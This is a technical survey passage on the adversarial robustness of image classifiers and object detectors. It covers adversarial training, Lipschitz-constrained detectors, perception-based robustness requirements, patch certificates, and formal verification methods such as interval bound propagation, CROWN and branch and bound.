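| Training | Clean images | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Against the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
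| Against the class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Against the box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Against the more damaging of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

An attack with a budget of only 2 grey levels reduces the ordinary detector's mAP to about 4. Zhang and Wang's detector keeps an mAP between 28.5 and 44.9 under attack, but it loses 24.1 points on clean images, a third of the original accuracy. On MS COCO, their method raised mAP under the RAP attack from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered it on clean images from 39.8 to 27.8.

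*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) reports significantly better robustness when a detector's adversarial training starts from a backbone that has already been adversarially trained. This training still covers only one kind of change, and *PBCAT* (2025) warns that ℓ∞ training may do poorly against patches and other attacks that could be carried out on physical objects.

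### LipSSD: limiting the network itself

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, take another approach and limit how strongly the network can react to any change. A function g is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 distance if, for every image x and every change δ,

$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

A change of size 3 in the image can then move the output by at most 3L. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a chain of layers with a constant of 1 each has a constant of at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Capping this factor alone lets the matrix shrink vectors in other directions, which weakens the gradients during training. LipSSD therefore keeps all the stretching factors close to 1. It also replaces the usual activation function with one that sorts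 values within small groups.

The constraint covers SSD's backbone, the extra layers that produce features at several scales, and the part that outputs class scores. One pooling layer in the backbone still has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The part that outputs box offsets is unconstrained because researchers do not yet know how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous quantities. The score cut-off and NMS are the same as in ordinary SSD. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs to improve accuracy, but this increases the Lipschitz constant.

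Neither version trains on attacked images. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on PASCAL VOC, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The last three attacks aim to produce false boxes, to make objects vanish and to change their labels.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Class loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Box loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
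| False boxes | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| Vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| Wrong labels | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

An ℓ2 budget of 3 is small. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 image, it changes each pixel value by about 1.5 grey levels. The mildest Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmarks moves an image of this size an ℓ2 distance of about 42, fourteen times the budget. Yet detectors are much more robust to that noise than SSD is to these attacks.

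LipSSD scores 22.1 points lower than SSD on clean PASCAL images, but the gap is much smaller on narrower tasks. On the driving images of KITTI, LipSSD scores 76.8 on clean images and SSD 79.8. Under the class-loss attack with a budget of 1, LipSSD scores 65.3 and SSD 22.9. On LARD, a dataset of runways seen from approaching aircraft, the clean scores are 94.8 for LipSSD and 95.1 for SSD, and the same attack reduces them to 22.4 and 2.6. LipSSD therefore still loses three quarters of its accuracy on LARD, under a budget that would allow only about 2% of the pixel values in these 1024 × 1024 images to change by one grey level each.

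Lébé and colleagues also trained SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial method, using an ℓ2 budget of 1, and attacked it with a budget of 5. It scored slightly lower than an SSD with the same training against the two attacks used in training (13.2 versus 16.8 for the class loss, 31.9 versus 33.3 for the box loss). It scored higher against all the others, for example 53.7 versus 38.4 for wrong labels. Removing batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features during training, raised the adversarially trained SSD's score on clean images from 46.6 to 64.1 and improved its scores under every attack. This layer may therefore explain some of the accuracy lost in Zhang and Wang's work.

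Lébé and colleagues state that their work does not provide a certified detector. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the class scores can move, which could show that a candidate's class stays the same if its top score leads by enough. But the design does not limit how far the candidate's box can move, and a certificate would also have to cover matching by IoU and the jumps that NMS introduces. The evidence for LipSSD's robustness is that six attacks did less damage to it than to SSD.

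### Other evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the largest recent test, attacks 61 detectors with PGD and a closely related method, each run for 20 steps. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images tended to be more robust to noise and weather, but they were not reliably better under attack. The benchmark uses general-purpose attacks so that the same test works for every architecture, but these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detectors.

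According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks built for convolutional detectors are much less effective against transformer-based ones, which have no anchors or NMS. But AFOG, an attack designed for transformers, succeeds within a small bound. A tester who had only the older attacks would have judged these detectors far more robust than they are.

Kang and Baek show that the measure of damage also matters. Their attack lowers the sum of all confidence scores. At 8 grey levels, it removed 99.6% of the detections of YOLOv3-tiny, a small conventional detector. EMS-YOLO, whose units communicate in binary spikes, kept 71% of its detections, but its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042. In one example, all five boxes moved to places with no object. Judged only by the number of boxes, EMS-YOLO would have seemed fairly robust. That number also depends on the search. When Kang and Baek used a stronger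 optimiser with 100 steps at the same bound, EMS-YOLO lost 89% of its detections, while its mAP fell to a similar 0.056.

Such differences make published results hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) blame the lack of standardised evaluation for slow progress in defending detectors.

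### What success and failure prove

If an attack finds even one x′ within the bound whose detections do not match the reference list, the requirement is false for that image at that ε and at every larger ε. Anyone can check this by measuring the distance and running the detector once on x′.

Failed attacks, however many, do not prove that a detector meets the requirement, because a better search may find a violation. When Zhang and Wang computed attacks on other detectors and applied them to their robust SSD, its mAP stayed at about 49, no lower than on clean images. An attack with the same budget computed on the robust SSD itself reduced its mAP to 29.1. Even that figure is only an upper limit on the detector's worst-case accuracy. LipSSD's scores on PASCAL VOC range from 52.0 to 16.6 across six attacks, and a seventh could produce a lower score. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found,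 in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, that attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass the patch defences they tested.

Some researchers rely on attacks because they have no proof method that can handle their detector. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, studied a small version of YOLOX that finds harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. They wrote formal requirements for the detector. One is that its chosen candidate box must keep its class and an objectness score above the cut-off when every pixel value can change by up to a fraction ε of itself. They judged a proof infeasible with their computing resources and ran PGD instead. If PGD found no violation within two minutes, they "considered" the requirement satisfied, but stated that this is not a formal guarantee.

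To estimate each box's margin, they began with the range from 0 to 0.08 and halved it five times, keeping the lower half after a violation and the upper half after a failed attack. The median threshold was 0.0073 for the original detector and 0.0137 after retraining on images that PGD had found. For the brightest pixels, these thresholds are about 2 and 3.5 grey levels. Each violation shows that the true margin is no larger than the level tested, but the margin may be much smaller, because a failed attack may have missed a violation.

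The requirement also differs from bounded invariance. It does not restrict the box's position, so the box could move off the wall without violating it. A violation also might not change the final output, because if the chosen candidate drops out, NMS may keep an overlapping one that it would otherwise have deleted. Aubard and colleagues list attacking several candidates at once as future work.

The thresholds may be higher after retraining because the detector became more robust, or because its gradients became less useful to PGD. The detector also became more selective, finding 54% of the labelled boxes in the clean validation images, down from 82%, while false detections fell from 76 to 15. The search starts from boxes that the detector finds, so losing the ones that are hardest to detect could raise the median even if no box became harder to attack.

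## Choosing the distance: requirements based on what people can see

Bounded invariance does not specify the size of ε, and researchers who study attacks and proofs mostly choose it by convention. Boyue Caroline Hu, Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki, Marsha Chechik and colleagues have proposed basing the limit on human vision instead. Under their proposal, a change that does not affect what a person sees in an image should not affect the detector either.

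### A street scene with faint noise

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) sets out a robustness requirement with three parts: a transformation, such as adding noise; a range for the transformation's settings; and, for each output of the detector, whether it must stay the same or change along with the image. Under noise, every output must stay the same. If an object moves within the image, its box must move by the same amount, which the paper calls equivariance, while its class and the size of its box must stay the same.

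To find the range for noise, they used VSNR, a formula from vision research that estimates whether a person can see a distortion. For one street photograph from BDD100K, VSNR rated Gaussian noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. They then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran YOLOv4, which now labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the clean photograph. Both changes violate bounded invariance, although the second made the output more accurate.

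The upper limit of 0.067 on the variance is hard to believe. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it means a standard deviation of 0.26, more than three times that of the mildest Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmarks, which is already easy to see. The noise in the test was much weaker, with a standard deviation of about 8 grey levels, so this objection doesn't apply to the example. But the example is a single photograph, and a formula was used in place of human viewers.

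### A measure of visible change

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the formula's result with experiments on people, but they still needed a scale for the results. The settings of a transformation are a poor scale, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash one out in a bright photograph. Mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values, is also a poor guide to how much change a person perceives.

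Their scale uses a second formula, visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. VIF is 1 for a perfect copy, falls towards 0 as the image degrades, and exceeds 1 if the change makes the picture clearer. The visual change is

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if VSNR rates the change invisible or } \text{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

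In one example, brightening a photograph of a car gave a visual change of 0.507, and putting it out of focus gave 0.985. People had no trouble recognising the car in either version, but ResNet50, a standard classifier, failed on the blurred one.

Visual change is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because two clearly different images can have a visual change of 0 if the second is sharper or has better contrast, and swapping the two images can change the value.

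### What people tolerated

The 2022 experiments covered eight transformations. Hu and colleagues began with 50 from two software libraries, kept the 45 that matched an entry in a checklist of hazards for computer vision, and dropped those that could not produce a continuous range of change, which left 31. They then chose one for each kind of hazard.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and five judged each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

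The group then sorted the altered images by visual change and, for each transformation, found two limits at which people started to do significantly worse. At the accuracy limit $t_c$, people's answers are correct less often than on the original images. At the agreement limit $t_p$, their answers match those for the original less often than they do for the 5% of images with the least change.

| Transformation | Accuracy limit $t_c$ | Agreement limit $t_p$ |
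|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifts of the red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's running text gives slightly different limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86. Contrast has the widest gap between the two limits. People began to answer differently at 0.28 but did not become less accurate until 0.77, which can happen when new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out.

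A limit set by a significance test depends on the amount of data, since a small drop in accuracy goes undetected in a small sample. With more participants, some of these limits would probably be lower. The limits are also specific to one task and one kind of image. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much blurrier photographs of CIFAR-10, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Within ImageNet the limits were stable, and two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave curves that were statistically indistinguishable from those for the full set.

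### Staying correct and staying the same

Correctness-preservation requires that, for visual changes up to the limit $t_c$, a network be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires that, for visual changes up to the limit $t_p$, the network keep its original answer at least as often as it does under the smallest changes. These requirements correspond to correctness under perturbation and bounded invariance, respectively, except that they concern averages over randomly altered images.

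The group checked 13 classifiers by sampling, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. A network can fail even when its accuracy barely drops. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a difference smaller than its estimated standard deviation. A network passes only if the samples show that it meets the requirements, so one whose accuracy did not change at all would rarely pass.

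Comparing the two requirements is more informative, because accuracy alone can make a classifier look more stable than it is. Of seven classifiers the group tested on CIFAR-10 images with JPEG compression, one ranked second for staying correct, with 96.6% accuracy, but last for keeping its answers, with 93.7%.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, enlarged the experiment to 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 categories. They averaged performance over the whole range of visual change, from 0 to 1, instead of looking for a limit. ImageNet-C covers this range poorly. For example, almost all of its images with Gaussian noise have a visual change above 0.5. The new test images changed some rankings, and no network matched people's accuracy over the whole range.

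For Gaussian noise, three of the 21 networks matched people at keeping the same answer throughout. The comparison favours the networks because no participant saw both versions of a photograph. Human "consistency" therefore measures agreement between different people, while a network's consistency measures agreement among its own answers.

People also responded almost identically to four kinds of noise, whereas most networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. A single limit based on human perception may therefore work for all four kinds, but networks still have to be tested on each kind separately.

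### The extension to detectors

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, applied the method to detectors by splitting detection into finding where an object is and naming it. Precision splits in the same way:

$$\text{precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{precision}_{\text{location}} \times \text{precision}_{\text{class, given location}}$$

If 80% of the boxes lie on an object and 90% of those have the right class, 72% of the detections are correct. If neither percentage drops under frost, their product does not drop either, so a detector that meets the separate requirements for locating and classifying objects also meets the requirement for detection. The reverse does not hold, because a detector can make up for locating objects less accurately by classifying them more accurately.

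Scoring location and naming separately shows differences that average precision misses. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people in PASCAL VOC photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far they met each requirement, they scored 0.77 and 0.81 for location, but 0.84 and 0.73 for naming. *DecompoVision* (ESEC-FSE, 2023) checked 13 widely used detectors in all, according to the conference's summary.

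There are fewer human data for detection than for classification. An online supplement, *Human Experiment*, lists only two transformations, frost and brightness. A second supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, describes finding one limit for precision and one for recall, then keeping the smaller. Detection needed separate experiments because limits from classifying whole photographs do not carry over to detectors. Blur that leaves a large car recognisable can make a distant pedestrian unrecognisable.

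### Where pixel distances go wrong

Two changes to a 640 × 640 street scene show how badly ℓ2 distance can match what matters in the picture. First, shift the whole image one pixel to the right. If neighbouring pixel values differ by 0.05 (root mean square), the ℓ2 distance is about 55, yet hardly anyone would notice. The ℓ∞ distance can approach 1 wherever a black edge meets a white one. Now take the original image and paint background over a distant pedestrian who is 10 pixels wide and 25 tall. If she differs from the background by 0.3 in each value, the ℓ2 distance is

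$$\sqrt{3 \times 10 \times 25 \times 0.3^2} \approx 8.2$$

Every ℓ2 ball large enough to contain the shifted image therefore also contains the image without the pedestrian. On that image, both bounded invariance and correctness under perturbation would require the detector to output a box for the missing pedestrian.

The conflict begins at ε = 4.1, well below 8.2. In the image halfway between those with and without the pedestrian, she is half-transparent, and this image is at a distance of 4.1 from each. If a detector were right about both original images and invariant within 4.1 of each, its output on the halfway image would have to match both a list with the pedestrian and a list without her. One-to-one matching rules this out, so no detector can meet these conditions at ε = 4.1 or more.

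Lower contrast reduces the limit further. The ℓ2 budget of 3 that Lébé and colleagues used in their attacks is enough to erase a person of this size who differs from the background by up to 28 grey levels. They did not design their attacks to do this, but the perturbation set allows it.

Florian Tramèr and co-authors demonstrated the problem with classifiers in 2020. They altered images so that people saw a different class, but kept the changes within bounds where the classifiers had been proved to keep their label, so the classifiers were provably wrong on the altered images. Training a network to ignore larger changes can therefore make it miss changes that matter. They described a trade-off between this error and the opposite one, reacting to changes that don't matter.

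The shift needs a different remedy because the boxes should move with the objects. A one-pixel shift hardly matters, since a box 10 pixels wide still has an IoU of 0.82 with its shifted copy. After a 10-pixel shift the two boxes no longer overlap, and bounded invariance would count the correct answer as an error. If T is the shift, the equivariant requirement is that F(T(x)) match T(F(x)), meaning that the detections on the shifted image should match the original detections shifted by the same amount.

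Visual change does not solve either problem by itself. Shen and colleagues restrict it to changes in pixel values because VIF is not suited to movement. Since VIF sums information over the whole image, erasing a pedestrian who occupies 0.06% of it should barely alter the score. The human-based requirements avoid this difficulty mainly because they also fix the transformation, such as frost or noise, which does not erase individual people. Without that restriction, the set of all images with a visual change below 0.84 would include many scenes with a person missing.

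### The case for ℓp balls

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, known together as ℓp balls, are still used despite these objections, partly because they are easy to work with. It is quick to check whether an image belongs to one, and a verifier can start from an exact interval for every pixel. VIF depends on statistics of both images at several scales, and the set of images below a given visual change has no such simple description, so Hu's group samples from it.

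Invariance within a small ball is also a sensible minimum requirement. The 2020 position paper argues that a change nobody can see must not alter the detections, whereas requiring invariance to visible changes needs a separate justification for each kind of change. If a perturbation of at most ε = 1/255 in ℓ∞ makes a detector miss a plainly visible pedestrian, the detector has failed under any reasonable view of what it should tolerate. Over-invariance is hardly a concern at that size, because an object that a change of one grey level can erase was already practically invisible.

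This defence works only for small bounds. It supports treating a violation as a fault, but a detector with no violations may still fail in light fog. A requirement can also be precise without using a distance ball, because a proof can cover the images produced by varying a few settings, as Brückner and colleagues do for brightness, contrast and blur.

### Distances that know about labels

Another approach keeps the geometry simple and changes which directions count. The projected displacement threat, a measure from 2025 for classifiers, looks at the labelled images of other classes around an image x. The direction u from x towards each of them is unsafe, because a change in that direction will eventually alter the true label. The size of a change δ is

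$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u, and g(x, u) is how far one can go that way before the label changes. A change in a direction unrelated to any other class counts as small even if its ℓ2 distance is large. If g were known exactly, no image with a threat of 1 or less would have a different true label, so every change of prediction within that bound would be a real mistake.

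In practice g has to be estimated, for example as half the distance to the nearest known example in that direction. On ImageNet, the measure can use 50 training images from each of 1,000 classes. For a photograph of a lionfish, severe Gaussian noise had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.88, and a change that altered the true label had almost the same distance, 0.90. The projected displacement threat was 0.51 for the noise and 3.30 for the label-altering change. It did less well with weather, with scores of 2.53 for snow and 2.31 for frost.

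Each unsafe direction sets one linear limit on δ, so the perturbation set is an intersection of half-spaces, which verifiers can in principle handle. Extending this approach from classifiers to detectors would be harder. An image with eight objects has at least eight unsafe directions in which one of them disappears, and more in which a new object appears, but the training photographs will seldom include the same street with one pedestrian missing.

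### Bounding the area instead

An attacker who can stick a printed patch on a wall does not need to keep any pixel close to its original value. The natural limit is the area of the patch. If the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot z$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and z can be anything. The perturbation set covers every content z and every allowed position of the mask. A patch on 2% of a 640 × 640 image can have an ℓ2 distance of up to 157, far beyond any ball in which invariance makes sense, but it leaves 98% of the image untouched. A proof can build on the untouched part.

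Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, did this for attacks that hide objects. Their system runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates, for each place in the image, whether any object is there. Each feature in the second network depends on only a small window of the image. A patch p pixels wide can then corrupt at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

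features along each side, where r is the width of the window and s the spacing between windows. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, this is 8 features out of the 52 along the side of a 416-pixel image. The network combines its features in a way that limits the influence of the corrupted ones. If it finds an object where the ordinary detector has no box, the system raises an alert.

For some objects, DetectorGuard can prove that no single patch of the given size will hide them without triggering an alert, whatever the patch shows and however much the attacker knows about the defence. The guarantee covers patches on the object, near it and far from it. Xiang and Mittal report that the defence lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%, because the second network can only raise alerts and the boxes still come from the ordinary detector.

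The certificate is weaker than bounded invariance. It holds if a box covers any part of the object or if the system raises an alert, so an attacker may still be able to make a vehicle stop by triggering alerts. It does not rule out wrong classes or detections of objects that aren't there. Xiang and Mittal prioritized missed objects because a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still brake.

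By late 2025, certificates that guarantee a warning had become very strong for image classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which classifies many copies of an image, each with a different region masked out. The masks are placed so that every possible patch is covered by at least one of them. HiCert warns if any copy gets a low-confidence label or a different label from the unmasked image.

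Suppose that every masked copy of a clean image gets either the true label or a label with low confidence. An attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier give the whole image a wrong label. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so the copy with that mask is identical to the clean image with the same mask. The classifier therefore gives this copy either the true label or a label with low confidence, and either result triggers the warning.

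Earlier methods of this type required every masked copy to get the same label. Allowing doubtful copies reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet from 9.1 to 0.1 percentage points, for patches covering 2% of the image, but it also makes the system warn about some clean images. Like DetectorGuard, HiCert assumes that everything outside the patch is unchanged, so its proof does not cover a patched image in which sensor noise has also changed the other pixels by one grey level.

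## Image classifiers: proving that one label cannot change

A proof for an ℓ∞ ball has to cover small changes to every pixel, unlike a patch certificate. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers, which have no boxes to match or duplicates to remove. Even for classifiers, exact proofs take a lot of computation.

### The requirement as a margin

A classifier computes a score $z_j$ for each class j and outputs the class with the highest score. Let y be the label that has to stay the same. The margin at an altered image x′ is the lead of y over its closest rival, and the requirement is that this lead stays positive over the whole ball:

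$$m(x') = z_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x'), \qquad \min_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} m(x') > 0$$

With ten classes, this means proving nine statements, each about the difference between two scores. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, proving them establishes both bounded invariance and correctness under perturbation.

The difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, the form most verifiers accept. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write the condition to be proved as $c^{\mathsf T} z + d \le 0$, where z is the vector of outputs, and the vector c and the number d are fixed. Intersection over union is a ratio of areas and doesn't fit this form, which is one reason proofs for detectors came later.

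Gowal and colleagues describe a violation that an attack missed in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one image of an "8", PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no image within ε = 0.1 that changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search of the same ball found one that the network labelled "2".

### Why an exact answer can take exponential time

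Most of the networks in this research use the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and a standard method called linear programming finds the smallest margin quickly. But each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations of states. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have only 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

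Many ReLUs stay on or stay off for every image in the ball, so they add no cases to check. The rest are unstable, and the computation needed for exact verification grows exponentially with their number, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof encodes a logical formula in a network. Take the 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. The expression

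$$1 - \text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks this clause, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A network can add up such terms for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

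The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes the clause total complete and all the penalties zero. The inputs range over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable is 0.5, so this is a query about a network on a ball. A verifier that settled every such query quickly would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known method does that. The problem is also in NP, because linear programming can quickly check whether a proposed combination of on and off states contains a violation.

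NP-completeness describes the hardest queries, so a particular query may still be easy. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, in a similar way. Three of the competing verifiers solved all 100, while two others solved 59 and 44.

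Katz's group also built a verifier, called Reluplex, that avoids many of the cases. It extends the simplex method for linear programming by temporarily letting a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input and correcting the inconsistencies as it proceeds. It splits a ReLU into its two states only if these corrections fail, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many splits turn out to be unnecessary. On the ACAS Xu networks, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds each. However, these networks have only five inputs, while even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072.

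### Intervals

The cheapest way to get a lower limit on the margin is interval bound propagation. It starts with an interval for each pixel, from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, and computes an interval for every quantity in each successive layer. Write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

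where |W| is W without its minus signs. For a ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

A small example shows why the intervals are often too wide. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

One of the two ReLUs is always zero, so m(x) = 1.5 − |x|, which is never below 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range from 0 to 1 and subtracts both maxima, so its lower bound is −0.5. The two ReLUs can't both equal 1, but the intervals don't record that they depend on the same x.

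The excess multiplies with each layer of a deep network. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. If each has size 0.1, the filter widens the intervals by a factor of 2.7, and ten layers with the same effect could widen them about 20,000-fold.

Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost tightness at the last layer. The scores for "cat" and "dog" depend on many of the same features, so the highest possible "dog" score and the lowest possible "cat" score may occur on different images. They therefore subtract one label's row of weights from the other's before bounding the result, which gives a tighter limit on the margin.

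### Lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Huan Zhang and co-authors introduced the best-known version, CROWN, in 2018. If the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). The x terms cancel when the lines are added, so their sum is 1 for every x and the margin is at least 0.5. This bound is exact, and computing it did not require splitting into cases.

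In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the pixels, $a \cdot x' + b$, that never exceeds the margin. The lowest value of this function over an ℓ∞ ball is easy to compute. Each pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, which gives

$$a\cdot x + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

The lower line may have any slope α between 0 and 1, and each choice gives a valid limit. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to look for the slopes that give the best limit, so the gradient method that PGD uses to find attacks also helps to construct a proof.

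### Cases

If the lower bound on the margin is still negative, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately, which is called branch and bound. In the first example, even plain intervals are enough after splitting at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x between −1 and 0.

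Linear relaxation needs splitting too when the margin bends both ways. Take

$$m(x) = 0.75 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x-0.5)$$

The margin's graph on [−1, 1] is W-shaped, with a minimum of 0.25 at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Without splitting, no choice of slopes gives a lower bound above −0.25. After a split at zero, the right half has only one unstable ReLU, in the term 2 ReLU(x − 0.5). With slope 0.5, this term is at least x − 0.5, so the margin is at least (0.75 − x) + (x − 0.5) = 0.25. The left half gives the same bound, which equals the true minimum and proves the requirement.

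Splitting the input range works for ACAS Xu, but a photograph has too many pixels. For larger networks, verifiers usually pick an unstable ReLU and treat its "on" and "off" states as separate cases. They discard a case once the lower bound on its margin is positive, and otherwise split it again. If they find an image with a negative margin, the property is false. In the worst case, the verifier has to fix every unstable ReLU, and the number of cases grows exponentially. The method is faster when tight bounds let it discard large groups of cases early.

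The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination.

### What verifiers settled in 2025

In VNN-COMP, an annual contest, verifiers run on rented computers of equal cost. A proof or a counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limits for all queries in a benchmark may total at most six hours. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four image benchmarks.

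| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 ResNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 3 networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |

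The competition reports the share of queries "solved", which counts both proofs and counterexamples: 64.5% for CIFAR-100, 87.5% for TinyImageNet, 62.5% for the transformers and 95.6% for traffic signs. A high share doesn't mean the networks are robust, since every solved traffic-sign query was a counterexample.

These shares also understate how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on randomly chosen images, because the organisers of the first three benchmarks removed images that basic CROWN could already prove robust. For the transformers, they also removed images on which PGD, with 1,000 restarts, found a violation. Of the 200 transformer queries that remained, α,β-CROWN proved 125 at ε = 1/255.

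The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their attention layers multiply variable quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. VGG-16, which classifies full-size ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it. Some of those queries allowed very limited changes, though, as they ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The competition also has a YOLO benchmark, but its requirement is much weaker than matching every detection.

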